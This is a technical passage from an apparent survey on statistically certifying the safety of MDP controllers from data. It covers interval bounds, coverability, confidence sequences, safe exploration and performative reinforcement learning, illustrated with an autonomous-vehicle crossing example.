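2. *Infer.* Turn the counts into lower limits on the transition probabilities with Hoeffding's inequality. Round i may use only δ/2ⁱ of the total error probability δ, divided equally among all transitions that the states seen so far could have.
3. *Solve.* Compute a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state seen so far. Each recorded next state gets its lower limit. The probability left over counts as 0 in the lower bound and as 1 in the upper bound. If the possible next states are known, it gets the lowest and the highest value among them instead.
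4. *Stop or repeat.* If the two bounds at the start state are within ε of each other, stop. Otherwise sample again, using the new bounds to choose actions.

The error probabilities of all rounds add up to at most δ, so the engineer can stop at any time and still have a valid interval, though perhaps a wide one. Ashok and colleagues give the example of an action that leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. If four of the first five tries hit the dead end, the Hoeffding margin at 10% error is 0.48. The dead end's probability is then bounded below by 0.32, which lowers the upper bound on reaching the target from 1 to 0.68. After 500 tries, the interval is about 0.1 wide.

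### How the bounds choose the next sample

From the second round on, the algorithm takes the action with the highest upper bound in every state. An action whose upper bound has dropped below that of an alternative gets no more samples, and neither do states reachable only through that action. The approach goes back to a 2014 paper by Tomáš Brázdil and others. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) extends that paper. The approach also saves work when all the probabilities are known, because the program builds only the part of the model that the bounds lead it to.

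If the engineer wants the *lowest* achievable risk, the algorithm reverses the rule and takes the action with the lowest lower bound. In typical logs from the crossing, waiting has a risk between 0.12% and 0.32%, and going has a risk between 0 and 2.5%. The algorithm goes, because going might be perfectly safe. If braking fails 1% of the time, the interval for going shrinks towards 0.1%, and there is little reason to wait again. If braking fails 5% of the time, about 1,000 "go" episodes with five crashes raise the lower bound for going to about 0.16%, and the algorithm switches to waiting, even though its estimate of the risk of going is still rough.

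This principle is usually called optimism in the face of uncertainty. In an interval MDP, it means computing the controller that would be best if every unknown probability had its most favourable value, running that controller, and narrowing the intervals with the results. When the algorithm looks for the worst-case risk, the favourable values are those that make a crash most likely, so it tries the actions that might still be most dangerous. In the state "near", for example, it would swerve.

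### Loops

Some runs never end, for example when a vehicle waits indefinitely. The simulation still has to stop, and the algorithm then has to decide whether the vehicle could have left "approach" later. If it wrongly concludes that the vehicle couldn't, it sets the risk there to zero, and the upper bound is false.

Ashok and colleagues use the minimum transition probability p_min to rule out an overlooked exit, as with an unseen next state. The algorithm requires enough visits without an exit to every pair that appears to stay in the loop, counted across all simulations. With p_min = 0.001 and an allowed error of 10⁻⁶ per transition, it needs about 13,800 visits per pair. After these visits, it stops the run and lowers the upper bounds in the loop. In the grey-box setting, it only has to wait until it has seen every possible next state.

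### What the loop costs

Earlier methods were unusable in practice. Ashok and colleagues describe a 2014 algorithm by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu that requires knowing how quickly the system settles into its long-run behaviour, which is as hard to compute as the answer itself. The algorithm must also be able to restart in any state and visit every state often enough. The 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and others requires none of this, but it collects a huge number of samples for a pair before it changes any bound. In the example with the dead end, that takes more than a billion steps.

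Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for up to 30 minutes on 16 standard verification problems, 11 of them MDPs and the rest two-player games. On 15 of the 16, the older algorithm would have needed at least 10³³⁸ steps before its first update. When the new algorithm was given the number of possible next states, it brought the interval below 0.01 on 15 problems. On one problem with 27,766 states, it explored only 7% of them. Without this number, it brought the interval below 0.1 on only six problems, and on five the interval stayed at its initial width of 1. A reliable list of next states therefore helps an engineer far more than additional computing time.

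These were simulations of known models, in which a run takes microseconds and a crash does no harm. A precision of 0.01 would also be too coarse to compare the risks at the crossing, which are 0.1% and 0.2%.

### Coverability

The concentrability coefficient measures how well given logs cover a controller. An engineer who is about to collect data wants to know how well *any* logs could cover the system. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* calls this *coverability* and defines it as the smallest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution can achieve:

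C_cov = min_μ max_π max_{s,a} d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where the maximum also runs over the steps of an episode and μ may differ between steps. It has a simple form. For one step, take the highest occupancy that any policy can give each pair, and add up these maxima. Data collected in proportion to them have no ratio larger than the sum. No data can do better, because if every ratio is at most C, each maximum is at most C · μ(s, a), and these add up to C.

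At the crossing, some policy always waits and some policy always goes, so the sum for step 1 is 1 + 1 = 2. In step 2, braking and swerving can each reach 0.1 and the finished episodes add about 1, so the sum is 1.2. The coverability is the larger of the two sums, 2, even though the driver's logs have an infinite all-policy coefficient. The gaps in the logs come from the driver's habits, not the structure of the system.

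Coverability is at most the number of state-action pairs and can be far smaller. A video game can show an enormous number of different images, but if a small set of hidden game states determines what happens, coverability grows only with that set. The paper proves that low coverability is enough for efficient exploration, even if the learner doesn't know which data distribution gives good coverage. The algorithm, GOLF, requires Bellman completeness. It keeps all candidate value functions that fit the data so far and follows the most optimistic one. If the total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1, GOLF's total shortfall against the best policy over K episodes of H steps is at most about H√(C_cov K), up to logarithmic factors.

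For an average shortfall of 0.001 at the crossing, this gives roughly 8 million episodes, but 10,000 were needed in practice. Like the offline sample-size formula, it has to hold for the worst system it covers.

Single-policy coverage does not help exploration in this way. The paper proves that the existence of data covering the best policy is not enough. Such data exist in every system, since the best policy's own runs cover it perfectly, but the learner would have to know the policy to produce them.

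### Checking until the interval is narrow enough

An algorithm that samples until its interval is narrow enough checks the data many times, which can raise its error rate above the nominal level. Suppose the engineer runs the new controller, recomputes the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit after every episode, and stops as soon as the limit is below 0.2%. If the true risk is exactly 0.2%, stopping always produces a false certificate. The first chance to stop comes after 1,497 episodes without a crash, which happens 5% of the time. The next chances come after about 2,370 episodes with one crash and about 3,150 with two. By episode 5,300, the chance of having stopped with a false certificate is about 13%, and it keeps rising.

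Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in the correctness proofs of six published procedures, among them the 2022 method of Marnix Suilen and colleagues for learning interval MDPs. Each procedure uses the full error probability again in every round, as if only the last round counted, even though it stops at that round because the interval looked good. Kueffner and colleagues did not find an implementation that reliably returned wrong answers. Most implementations use Hoeffding's inequality, whose intervals are so wide that they can compensate for many repeated checks. The mistake matters more as the intervals get tighter, and with the tighter Clopper-Pearson intervals the procedure is provably unsound for some settings.

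In theory, Ashok and colleagues avoided the error by halving the error probability in every round, although Kueffner and colleagues report that the published program did not divide it properly. But if all rounds are equally long, as in the experiments by Ashok and colleagues, the data grow in proportion to the number of rounds i, and so does ln(2ⁱ), the term in the margin that accounts for the shrinking error probability. The two cancel, so the margins stop shrinking. With 10,000 episodes per round at the crossing, the Hoeffding margin never falls below about 0.006 for "go" and about 0.019 for "brake". The bound on the new controller's risk would stay above 0.3% however many rounds were run. Making each round longer than the last avoids this.

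A *confidence sequence*, which is valid at all sample sizes at once, avoids the rounds altogether. If Cₙ is the interval computed from the first n records of a row and p is the true probability, it promises that

Pr(p is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

while an ordinary confidence interval makes this promise only for one n at a time. The engineer can therefore stop whenever the result is good. The scores from the section on confidence sets show why such intervals exist. Each new record multiplies the score of p by the predicted probability of what happened divided by its probability under p. If p is the true value, this factor is 1 on average, so the expected score stays at 1 however long the log grows. An inequality due to Jean Ville says that such a process ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

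Kueffner and colleagues divide the error probability over the rows once, give every row its own confidence sequence, and update the bounds as the records arrive. Their best version, the "value test", scores whole rows instead of single transition probabilities, so it doesn't have to divide the error probability among the next states. It then finds the row that gives the worst average value among those not yet excluded.

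They compared 20 variants on 16 standard models. For each model, they divided a variant's number of samples by that of the best variant, then averaged these ratios.

| Method | Samples relative to the best method for each model |
|---|---|
| Value test, updated continuously | 1.3 |
| Rounds, Clopper-Pearson, error probability shrinking as 1/i² | 5.9 |
| Rounds, Clopper-Pearson, error probability halved each round | 19 |
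| Method of Ashok and colleagues, reimplemented | 50 |

The paper's main claim is that its tool needs 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. That figure compares the old method with whichever variant was best on each model. With the value test alone, the factor is about 38. Much of the gain comes from simpler changes, because rounds with better intervals and a better schedule need only 5.9 times as many samples as the best variant. Confidence sequences and continuous updating account for the remaining factor of about 4.5 between those rounds and the value test. The models were of moderate size, and each run was limited to two minutes.

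Being able to check the bound at any time requires more episodes. With the two-row certificate at the crossing, an engineer who commits to exactly 10,000 "go" episodes and checks once gets a bound below 0.2% a little more than half the time. An engineer who uses the confidence sequence from the section on confidence sets, and stops as soon as the bound is low enough, typically needs about 37,000. But if that one check gives a bound that is too high, the engineer with the fixed plan can't simply add more episodes.

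### When no sample size is enough

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, address a narrower problem, proving that a fixed controller reaches a target with probability 1. For example, an engineer might want to show that a waiting vehicle eventually gets away from the crossing. Their certificate is a *ranking supermartingale*, which gives every state a non-negative number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target. Since the number can't go below zero, the system reaches the target with probability 1. The expected number of steps to the target is a natural choice, because it falls by exactly one per step on average.

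They prove that no algorithm can learn such a certificate, or check a proposed one, from a number of samples that depends only on the size of the system and the confidence level. The reason is the same as for the coin tossed forever. If the system leaves some state only with a tiny probability ε, a learner needs about 3/ε samples to be right 95% of the time, and ε is unknown.

If the engineer knows p_min, a certificate computed from an estimated model also holds for the real system as long as the total estimation error across all transition probabilities is below (p_min/2)ᴰ / D. Here D is the largest number of steps that any state needs to reach the target by its shortest route. With p_min = 0.1 and D = 10, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁴.

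This condition is much stricter than necessary. Akshay and colleagues computed certificates for seven small systems and then altered the transition probabilities slightly. The sufficient condition failed on three systems, in one case by a factor of more than 100, but all seven certificates were still valid. They altered the probabilities by hand rather than estimating them from samples, so the test is little guide to how much data a real case would need.

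An engineer who has a complete list of states may not need the certificate. Akshay and colleagues show that, in a finite system, the controller reaches the target with probability 1 from every state exactly when every state has a possible path to the target. Every recorded transition is possible, so records that contain a path from each state to the target prove the claim without any probability estimates. Transitions missing from the records don't affect the proof, because they can only lead to states on the list, which also have paths to the target. This method works only for claims that hold with probability 1, so a bound on crash risk still requires the probabilities.

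### Who bears the risk of exploring

Before an engineer can certify a row from data, someone has to try it, even if it can end in a crash. On a public road, these trials put other people at risk too. To show that braking in "near" fails at most 2% of the time, the engineer needs 183 brakings without a crash, or more if some end in one.

Testing in a simulator avoids real crashes, but the resulting certificate applies to the simulator. Suppose a simulator gives a failure rate of 1% for braking, from millions of trials. The new controller's risk stays below 0.2% only if the real rate is below 2%, so the engineer needs a guarantee that the simulator underestimates this rare failure rate by less than one percentage point. Getting that guarantee from real brakings takes about as many of them as certifying the row directly. A simulator therefore reduces the number of real crashes only when there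 is other evidence that it is accurate, such as well-tested physics of tyres and brakes. It is harder to find such evidence for how the other driver reacts.

Another option is to explore only with controllers that already have an acceptable certificate. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the expected cost of every episode to stay below a limit, including the episodes used for learning. If a crash has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, this limits the probability of a crash. Their method draws many plausible models of the system and accepts a controller only if it meets a somewhat stricter limit in all of them. It then picks the best accepted controller that will also yield enough new information, so it deviates from the best one to explore only when that one would yield too little.

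The method requires an initial controller that is safe, with some margin, under every model that is plausible before learning begins. This controller can come from logs or from a simulator with a bound on its error. The theory also requires many sampled models, about 490,000 for four state variables and moderate values of the other constants. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

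In the crossing example, suppose the company accepts a certified risk of 0.4% per episode while it collects data. The upper limit on risk is 0.32% for waiting and 2.5% for going, so the controller may go in about 3.9% of episodes. The next 10,000 episodes bring the total to about 58 brakings. If none of these ended in a crash, the limit for going falls to about 0.8%, and the share of "go" can rise to at least 18%. (This ignores the correction for repeated looks at the data, which would slow the process down.) After another 10,000 episodes there are about 240 brakings, and the limit for going is close to the limit for waiting. Exploration starts slowly, speeds up, and takes perhaps three times as long as always going from the start. If braking turns out to be dangerous, the share of "go" stays small and few people are exposed.

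Leaving a row forbidden adds no crashes. It only gives up whatever improvement the row might have allowed, and the engineer can put a limit on that improvement. Swerving could at best prevent every crash in "near". The new controller has a risk of 0.1%, all of it from braking there, so allowing "swerve" could lower the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. Allowing "go" would lower it by about the same amount if braking fails 1% of the time, and not at all if braking fails 5% of the time.

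For "go", the engineer can weigh this against the crashes that exploration would cause. If braking fails 5% of the time, the optimistic rule stops choosing "go" after about 1,000 episodes and about three extra crashes. If braking fails 1% of the time, going prevents about one crash per 1,000 episodes. If the two cases are equally likely, exploring reduces the expected number of crashes if the vehicles will pass such crossings more than about 3,000 times. For "swerve", the logs contain no evidence that a safe outcome is likely, and testing it would mean swerving in front of other vehicles hundreds of times. That testing belongs on a test track, and until it is done the row should stay forbidden.

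## When the deployed controller changes the system

Exploration can fill the empty rows, but its records describe how the system behaved under the exploring controller. At the crossing, other drivers may leave room for the vehicle while it goes in 4% of episodes, but not once it always goes. The transition probabilities then depend on the policy, so controller-independence fails. Researchers first studied such performative systems for predictive models, which have no states or actions.

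### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, represent the response to deployment with a distribution map D(θ), the distribution of the data after deployment of a model with parameters θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on those data. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that neither property implies the other in general.

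Stability can fail in a navigation app, because drivers move to streets labelled quiet and avoid streets labelled busy. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, model this with two numbers, a and b. If a street is busy with probability p before the app exists, the label "busy" changes the probability to a·p and the label "quiet" changes it to (1 − b)p + b. With p = 0.3, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, a street labelled quiet is busy 51% of the time, and a street labelled busy is busy 15% of the time. Each label makes the other more accurate, so neither is stable, and an app that retrains on the latest traffic keeps switching between them.

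A prediction can also be stable because it causes what it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe models that predict whether a patient will die. If clinicians respond to a bad prognosis by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the model looks accurate. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would die with full treatment and 95% without it. Predicting survival for the whole group is then wrong 40% of the time, and predicting death is wrong 5% of the time. Both predictions are stable, but predicting death is performatively optimal when measured by accuracy, even though it leads to more deaths.

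Their other example shows the opposite effect. A hospital model flags patients who are likely to be readmitted, and the follow-up care this triggers prevents the readmission. Fybish and Susnjak explain how both effects arise but don't report their sizes, and Kehrenberg and colleagues likewise use the navigation app as an illustration. Measuring such an effect requires comparing the system with and without the model. For example, a hospital could show the readmission score to a random half of its clinicians and compare patients with equal scores across the two groups. If follow-up cuts the readmission rate of flagged patients from 30% to 15%, this comparison would show both rates. A team with only post-deployment records would see 15% and might retrain the model to call these patients low-risk, which would end the follow-up.

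*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues cannot compare using a model with using none, because it considers only situations in which some model is in use. The paper therefore distinguishes a *deployment effect*, the difference between those two cases, from a *retraining effect*, the difference between two versions of the model. A stable model has a retraining effect of about zero, whatever its deployment effect. For a controller verified from human logs, the deployment effect is the one that can invalidate the certificate.

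Kirev and colleagues prove that learning from data collected before deployment is impossible if the response to deployment can be arbitrary. If the engineer knows the form of the response, as in the navigation model with given a and b, they can correct each old record for the coming shift, and any class of classifiers that is learnable without the response remains learnable with it.

### Policies with their own transition probabilities

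*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended these ideas to MDPs. Deploying a policy π changes the transition probabilities to P_π and the rewards to r_π. Let V(π | π′) be the average total discounted reward of π in the system that results from deploying π′. The *performative value* of π is V(π | π), its average total discounted reward in the system that results from deploying π itself.

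- π is performatively stable if V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π) for every policy π′.
- π is performatively optimal if V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π′) for every policy π′.

The definition of stability compares all policies in one system, the one that π induces. Optimality compares each policy in its own system.

Mandal and colleagues show the difference between a stable policy and the best policy with an example that has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes a in a share θ of cases, a earns 1/2 − εθ and b earns 1/2 + εθ. With ε = 0.2, b earns more whenever θ is above zero, so only the policy that always takes b is stable. That policy earns 0.5 per step, because b's bonus is zero at θ = 0. The best policy takes a in a quarter of cases, earning 0.45 from a and 0.55 from b, or 0.525 on average. It isn't stable, because an optimiser given these rewards would switch entirely to b, which would remove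 the bonus.

Drivers' reactions at the crossing can produce the same pattern. Suppose braking in "near" fails with probability 0.01 + 0.02θ, where θ is now the share of episodes in which the vehicle goes. At θ = 1, the failure rate is 3%, the same rate used earlier to illustrate a dynamics shift.

| Share of "go" | Risk of an episode with "go" | Risk of an episode with "wait" | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
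| 2% (logging driver) | 0.104% | 0.2% | 0.198% |
| 25% (optimal) | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.1875% |
| 50% (stable) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

When the controller goes 50% of the time, going and waiting are equally risky, so no other policy does better in the resulting system. This stable controller is still slightly more dangerous than the human driver it replaces. The best controller goes 25% of the time, but an engineer who retrained it on data from its own deployment would conclude that it should go more often.

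### Repeated retraining

When a system has changed, the obvious response is to collect new data, compute the best policy for them, deploy it and repeat. For predictive models, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and the data distribution changes only slightly when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

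At the crossing, rebuilding the controller from new logs after each deployment doesn't converge, even with perfect data. Under the driver's policy, going looks safer than waiting, so the engineer deploys a controller that always goes. Other drivers adapt, which makes waiting safer, so the next controller always waits. The other drivers then leave room again, going becomes safer, and the cycle restarts.

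Mandal and colleagues stop such jumps with a *regulariser*, a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared occupancies. Visiting a few pairs very often is now expensive, so the best policy changes gradually as the estimated rewards change. If the engineer applies the penalty only to the choice in "approach", the share of "go" in the next round is

θ_new = 1/2 + (0.001 − 0.002 θ_old) / (2λ),

cut off at 0 and 1. With λ = 0.002, the share runs through 2%, 74%, 38%, 56% and 47% and settles at 50%. With any λ below 0.001 it keeps jumping. The penalty pulls towards an even split, which here happens to be the stable point. In general it shifts the point to which retraining converges.

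The general theorem assumes that the system responds smoothly. If d and d′ are the occupancies of two policies, the rewards may differ by at most ε_r times the Euclidean distance between d and d′, and the transition table by at most ε_p times that distance. Retraining then converges to the stable policy of the regularised problem if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

With twice this λ and γ = 0.9, the occupancies come within 0.01 of the stable ones after about 30 rounds. But for the four states of the crossing, with γ = 0.9, fixed rewards and ε_p of about 0.02, the required λ is 384,000, compared with 0.001 in the one-step calculation. Rewards of at most 1 per step can then shift any occupancy by less than 0.00001, so the penalty effectively determines the policy. The penalty is smallest when visits are spread evenly over all state-action pairs, including those in the crash state,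 so a penalty this large favors policies that crash more often.

Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the policy that retraining reaches falls short of the best policy for the system it produces, when reward is measured without the penalty. At the crossing, this bound is about 640,000 before its constant factor, and the total reward can't exceed 10, so the bound gives no usable number for a system like this one. The theorem does show that retraining can converge when responses are smooth.

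In their experiments, retraining converged with far smaller penalties. One agent steered through a grid towards a goal, and a group of others could vote to override each move. After every retraining round, the group adjusted its votes to the new policy. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the group reacted smoothly but not when it reacted abruptly. With a smooth reaction held fixed, retraining converged only if λ was large enough.

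*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) replaces the dependence on the number of states with a dependence on the number of features. In this setting, the sensitivity of the transition probabilities to the deployed controller must stay below a fixed limit, however large the penalty λ is.

### Every round has its own coverage problem

These convergence results first assume that the engineer sees the whole changed system after each deployment. In practice the engineer sees only what the deployed policy visits, so each round is an offline learning problem with the last deployed controller as the logging policy. Mandal and colleagues require a number B such that, for every policy the learner might deploy, the best policy for the resulting system visits no state-action pair more than B times as often as the deployed policy does. B therefore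 bounds the single-policy concentrability coefficient in every possible round.

The retraining cycle at the crossing violates this. After a round in which the vehicle always waits, the new logs contain no "go" actions, and they don't show that other drivers have started to leave room again. The regulariser helps here too because it keeps every action in use, but at a crossing this would include unsafe actions such as swerving.

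The number of records needed per round grows with A²B²/δ⁴, where δ is now the tolerated distance from the stable occupancies. If the driver's logs supply the first round and the best next controller goes half the time, B is 25. With δ = 0.1 and the same sensitivity as before, the formula gives about 160 million records, before constants and logarithms. The engineer also can't simply add the records from earlier rounds, because when the system responds to the controller, the human driver's 20 brakings and those of a controller that always goes come from different distributions. If the system didn't respond, all logs would describe the same rows and more data would always help.

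### Slow responses and outside changes

Other drivers need time to notice a new kind of vehicle. Rank and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model a system that moves gradually towards its response to the current policy, and propose a retraining method that converges faster to a stable policy in this setting. An engineer who estimates risk while drivers are still adapting may stop collecting data too early. If drivers close half of the remaining gap to their eventual behaviour each month after the vehicle starts always going, braking fails 2%, 2.5% and 2.75% of the time in the first three months. Pooled data from these months give a risk of 0.24%, but the risk eventually reaches 0.3%.

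Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the vehicle. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, assume that a share 1 − αₜ of the data in round t responds to the deployed model, while the remaining share αₜ changes independently of it. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ) times the factor for a fully responsive system, so a larger unresponsive share helps retraining converge. At the crossing, λ = 0.0005 gives a factor of 2, and retraining jumps between extremes. If 60% of the other drivers never react to the vehicle (αₜ = 0.6), the factor falls to at most 0.8 and retraining converges.

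The stable model now moves, however. Lee and Zrnic bound the total excess loss over all rounds by a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable model travels. Retraining works if outside conditions change slowly but can do badly if they fluctuate. The result covers predictive models, not MDPs, and because it bounds only the sum over rounds, the loss in a single round can still be large.

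### Aiming for the optimal policy

Retraining optimizes a policy for the system that the previous policy induced, so it ignores how the system will respond to the new one. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, measure this response by slightly perturbing the current policy in random directions and evaluating each perturbed policy in the system that it induces. Their algorithm then moves towards the policies that perform better. They report that it is the first method proven to reach a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time.

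At the stable point of the crossing, the method would detect that going less often lowers the risk, which retraining can't. A controller that goes 45% of the time has a risk of 0.1955%, compared with 0.2055% for one that goes 55% of the time. But the difference is only 0.01 percentage points. For it to equal two standard errors, each controller needs about 1.6 million episodes after drivers have adapted to it. To reach precision ε, the theorem requires a number of such evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor. For ε = 0.01, this is 100 million before constants.

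The proof also assumes that the response is smooth, that the regulariser is strong compared with the response, and that every policy visits every state with at least some fixed frequency. The last condition fails at the crossing, where a controller that always waits never enters "near". The regulariser rewards randomness in the policy, and the algorithm searches only among policies that give every action a minimum probability, so the policy it finds will sometimes swerve, whatever the data show about swerving. That policy is optimal for the reward plus the bonus for randomness.

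### Stability without assumptions about the response

It is doubtful that traffic responds smoothly to changes in a controller, since a driver may suddenly change habits after one near miss. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the smoothness assumption by looking for a mixture of policies instead of a single one. The engineer draws a policy from the mixture at the start of each episode, and Mandal assumes that the system responds to that policy rather than the whole mixture. This assumption fits opponents who can see which policy they face, but other drivers are more likely to respond to the behaviour they have met over weeks.

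A mixture is *globally stable* if no fixed policy would do better on average in the systems that the mixture induces. The test for *local* stability covers only small deviations. It averages the gains and losses at each state in the same way, but weights the states by how often the deployed policies visit them rather than by how often the alternative would.

Mandal's algorithm reaches local stability however abruptly the system responds. In every round it raises the probability of each action in proportion to an exponential of the action's value, weighted by how often the deployed policy visits the state. The mixture of all T deployed policies has a local gap of at most

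(1 / (1 − γ)²) · √(S ln A / (2T)).

For four states, two actions and γ = 0.9, reducing this bound to 0.1, or 1% of the largest possible total reward, takes about 1.4 million deployments. The version that learns from samples also requires being able to start runs from any state and action, which at the crossing includes putting the vehicle in "near" and swerving.

Mandal shows that global stability isn't always achievable, using a chain of H stages that a system has to survive. At each stage one of two actions is safe and the other fails with probability 2ε. Which action is safe depends on the deployed policy, and it is always the one that makes that policy survive less often. With ten stages and a 10% failure probability for the unsafe action, the best policy chooses at random and survives 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A mixture of policies that choose the first action slightly more or slightly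 less than half the time, with each version of the chain occurring half the time, is locally stable to any desired accuracy. But always taking the first action in the same systems would survive 67% of the time, the average of 100% and 35%, so the mixture is not globally stable.

The alternative appears to beat the mixture only because the definition doesn't let the system respond to it. If an engineer deployed it, the chain would change in response, and the alternative would survive 35% of the time. This kind of instability is no reason to change the controller. A controller can have a local gap of practically zero and still fail 40% of the time.

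A variant of the algorithm approaches global stability, up to an error term of γε_P / (1 − γ)³, if the transition probabilities of every row stay within a total distance ε_P of a fixed reference under every policy. At the crossing, ε_P is 0.02 and the error term is 18, which is more than any policy can earn. Mandal also proves a lower bound on the error of γε_P / (8(1 − γ)), or 0.02 here, for learners that see only the trajectories of the policies they deploy, and concludes that the error term is unavoidable.

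The proof of this lower bound uses a system with at least 20 actions, one of which is slightly better than the others if the learner takes it less than half the time and slightly worse otherwise. The bound applies to learners with at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories, where K is the number of actions. For 20 actions and ε_P = 0.02, that is about 2,080 trajectories. A learner that had identified the special action could alternate between taking it exactly half the time and just under half, and no fixed policy would then do noticeably better. This bound therefore results from a shortage of data. The lower bound that holds even with unlimited data comes from the chain. It is smaller, grows with the square of ε while εH is below 1, and applies to every mixture.

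### What stability is worth to a verifier

Stability removes one source of error, the difference between the system that produced the data and the system in which the controller runs. The regularised retraining at the crossing, with λ = 0.002 and perfect data in every round, shows this.

| Round | Share of "go" | Risk according to the previous round's system | Actual risk after drivers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
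| 1 | 74% | 0.129% | 0.236% |
| 2 | 38% | 0.218% | 0.191% |
| 3 | 56% | 0.187% | 0.207% |
| 4 | 47% | 0.206% | 0.197% |
| Limit | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The two columns agree in the limit of repeated retraining. The largest error comes in the first round, when the vehicle's behaviour changes most and the engineer has only the human driver's logs. In that round, the estimated risk is a third lower than the driver's, but the actual risk is a fifth higher than the driver's. A theorem about the limit of retraining doesn't bound the risk of the controllers deployed before that limit is reached.

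But an engineer doesn't need a stable controller to make the columns agree. Any controller left in place long enough produces logs of the system as it has changed in response, with a concentrability coefficient of 1. The engineer could deploy the vehicle that goes 25% of the time and wait for the others to adapt, without retraining it. Its own logs would then support a valid certificate, and its risk is lower than the stable controller's. With a true risk of 0.1875%, it takes around 25,000 episodes to bring the upper limit down to 0.25%, and during those episodes the vehicle runs without a certificate that covers the others' response.

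A stable policy is the best one for the system that results from deploying it, but the definition limits neither its crash probability nor how far that system can differ from the one in the human driver's logs. Retraining would not change the stable controller at the crossing, yet replacing the driver with it nearly doubles the failure rate of braking, from 1.04% to 2%. To bound the controller's risk before deployment, the engineer has to widen the certificate by an assumed limit on how much the system responds to the controller.

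## Making a guarantee allow for the system's response

To widen a certificate, an engineer has to decide which probabilities could change after deployment, and by how much. More logs from the human driver don't help with either decision, and they can even do harm, because a larger dataset tightens the certificate without allowing for any change.

### How more data produces a false certificate

Suppose pedestrians also use the crossing, so an encounter in "near" may be with a pedestrian. They learn that the new vehicle always brakes, so they step out in front of it more often. The probability of "near" after "go" triples from 0.1 to 0.3. If braking still fails 1% of the time, the new controller's risk is 0.3%, compared with 0.2% for the human driver.

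The table shows the two-row certificate for typical logs of different sizes, all recorded before pedestrians changed their behaviour.

| Logged episodes | Limit on "near" | Limit on a crash after braking | Certificate | Correct after the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.150 | 0.168 | 2.5% | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.114 | 0.036 | 0.41% | Yes |
| 200,000 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.28% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 0.104 | 0.015 | 0.16% | No |

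With a million episodes, the certified risk is below the human driver's risk, so the engineer would replace the driver with a controller that is 1.5 times as dangerous.

The certificate from 10,000 episodes still holds, but only by luck, since its limit on "near" is also false. The bound holds because 20 brakings were too few to rule out a failure rate of 16.8%, far above the true 1%. If pedestrians stepped out so late that braking failed 10% of the time, the risk would be 3%, and this certificate would be false too.

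### A tolerance for every row

The easiest remedy needs no new data. The engineer chooses a tolerance η and assumes that no row will change by more than η in L1 distance after deployment. Baheri and Wei's rule for states with missing history, which adds at most Tη/2 to a T-step bound, also works for a change of controller. If the logged row is within β of the estimate and the new row is within η of the logged row, the new row is within β + η of the estimate. A confidence set with this larger radius contains the new row, provided that the response doesn't create a next state missing from the engineer's list.

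At the crossing, the pedestrians' response shifts a probability of 0.2 from "clear" to "near", which is an L1 distance of 0.4. Over two steps, the rule adds 0.4 to the certificate, so the bound on the risk is about 40%, too high to be useful.

Running robust value iteration on the widened rows gives a tighter bound than adding the maximum. With 0.2 added to both limits from a million episodes, the bound is 0.304 × 0.215, or 6.6%, which is still 33 times the human driver's risk. Most of that bound comes from assuming that braking could fail 20 percentage points more often because pedestrians changed their habits.

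The tolerance ε_P in Mandal's stability results is similar, but it bounds each row's distance from a fixed reference. The rows under two policies can lie on opposite sides of that reference and so differ by up to 2ε_P. Unless the logged system is the reference, the engineer has to set η to 2ε_P.

### Widening only the rows that involve people

Stopping in time depends largely on the vehicle's tyres, its brakes and the road, while the person determines whether they step out. The engineer can therefore keep the measured limit on braking and raise only the limit on "near". With a million logged episodes, this gives the following certificates.

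| Allowed rise in the probability of "near" | Certificate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% |
| 0.025 | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 0.31% |
| 0.2 | 0.47% |
| Any | 1.5% |

Allowing a rise of 0.2 gives a bound of about 0.5%, which is above the true risk of 0.3%. The engineer can also start from a target risk and use the table to find the largest rise it allows. To claim that the new controller is no riskier than the human driver, the engineer has to argue that "near" will become at most 2.5 percentage points more likely. People who know the crossing can debate that claim much more easily than a value of η.

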